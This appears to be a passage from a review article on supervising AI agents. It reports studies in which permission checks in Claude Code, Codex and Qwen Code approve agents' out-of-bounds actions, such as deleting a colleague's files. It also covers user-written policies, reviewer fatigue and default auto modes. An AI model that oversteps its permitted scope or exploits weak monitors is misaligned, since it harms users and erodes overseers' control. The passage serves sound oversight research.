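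The trigger counts only blocks, so a harmful action that the check wrongly approves does not bring the session closer to manual approval. When the session does switch to manual approval, the person who receives the prompts may have been out of the loop for an hour. If Claude Code is running with no user present, it shuts the session down instead of prompting. That is safer than waiting indefinitely for an answer or deciding alone, as the early versions of the office assistant Friday did.

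### What an automated check can't know

A clearly dangerous command is easier to judge than a harmless-looking one that the user wouldn't have wanted. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the harmless-looking kind. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files too, and the check allows it.

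While the agents worked, the three checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have allowed. Yang and colleagues then reran the checks on the same actions, with and without a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete.

| Check | Wrongly approved, vague request | Wrongly approved, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, vague request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
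|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model did not reliably help. Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. It is debatable whether the check was wrong to approve these, since nobody had given it the rule. A human reviewer might have recognised the colleague's name, but the researchers didn't test people.

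The exact percentages are unstable, since Claude Code's check wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs. The added sentences also contained the rules the researchers used for marking, so the results show the most that clear instructions could achieve. Even so, stating the limits in one sentence at the start helped more than using a better model. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs. The sentence works like the prohibitions in Miller's delegation scheme, where one coarse command rules out many small mistakes, although the user still has to think of the right limit beforehand.

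### Writing the rules in advance

A user could also set standing rules and answer fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

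One group approved every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had picked for review. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
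| Model picks out actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The rules protected people least, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 did so automatically. In the second group, the model had sent all seven actions to the user, so a person had approved every one that went ahead.

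These percentages aren't comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, where the commands were plainly dangerous. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were ones a user might welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which at least 84% of each group allowed. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully random. The result is still a reason to be wary of "ask" as a compromise, because asking postpones the decision until the user may be inclined to say yes.

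### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of today's agents makes people worse at supervising them. Developers rely on users to catch serious mistakes, but agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than users can review them. Users get used to approving and, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators, lose the skill and knowledge they would need to step in.

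Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop to Bainbridge's argument. Developers often train and evaluate agents on what users approve. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries would make careless approval even more likely.

Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, although 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Lasting loss of skill among people who supervise agents is less certain, because much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as potential.

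They propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors and checks whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI |
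| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks, rotate and work in shifts |
| Role design | The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it |

An organisation could plant errors to measure how accurately people review, which a rejection rate doesn't show. Anthropic used the same method on its testers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. The engine-monitoring experiments with planned manual periods give some support for regular work without AI. Friction needs care, because more prompts are likely to lead to more automatic approvals. Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested the package on people supervising agents.

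They answer three objections. They answer the first, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, by saying that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts. They agree that better tools and explanations would help but say these can't prevent fatigue or make up for missing expertise. They also doubt that better-aligned agents will make supervision unnecessary, partly because users want different things. Yang and colleagues' results support this last reply, since even a perfectly obedient agent can't follow a limit that nobody has stated.

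Auto mode reduces fatigue by removing most of the decisions, but it also gives users less practice in making them. Anthropic's studies don't show how well someone who has relied on auto mode for months judges the prompts that appear after the third block.

### What the products do by default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default on every plan, and Claude Code falls back to manual approval where auto mode isn't available. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on several plans. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

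According to Yang and colleagues, Codex and Qwen Code offer both manual approval and an automated check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that the coding agent Devin asks users to approve a plan instead of each step, and shows them file changes in full. By default, the general-purpose agent Manus asks for permission with almost no information about the action.

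Changing the default also changes what happens when the user does nothing. With manual approval, the agent stops at the next prompt if the user has left the room. In auto mode it continues, and unless it gets stuck or has a question, the user may return to finished work they have not helped check.
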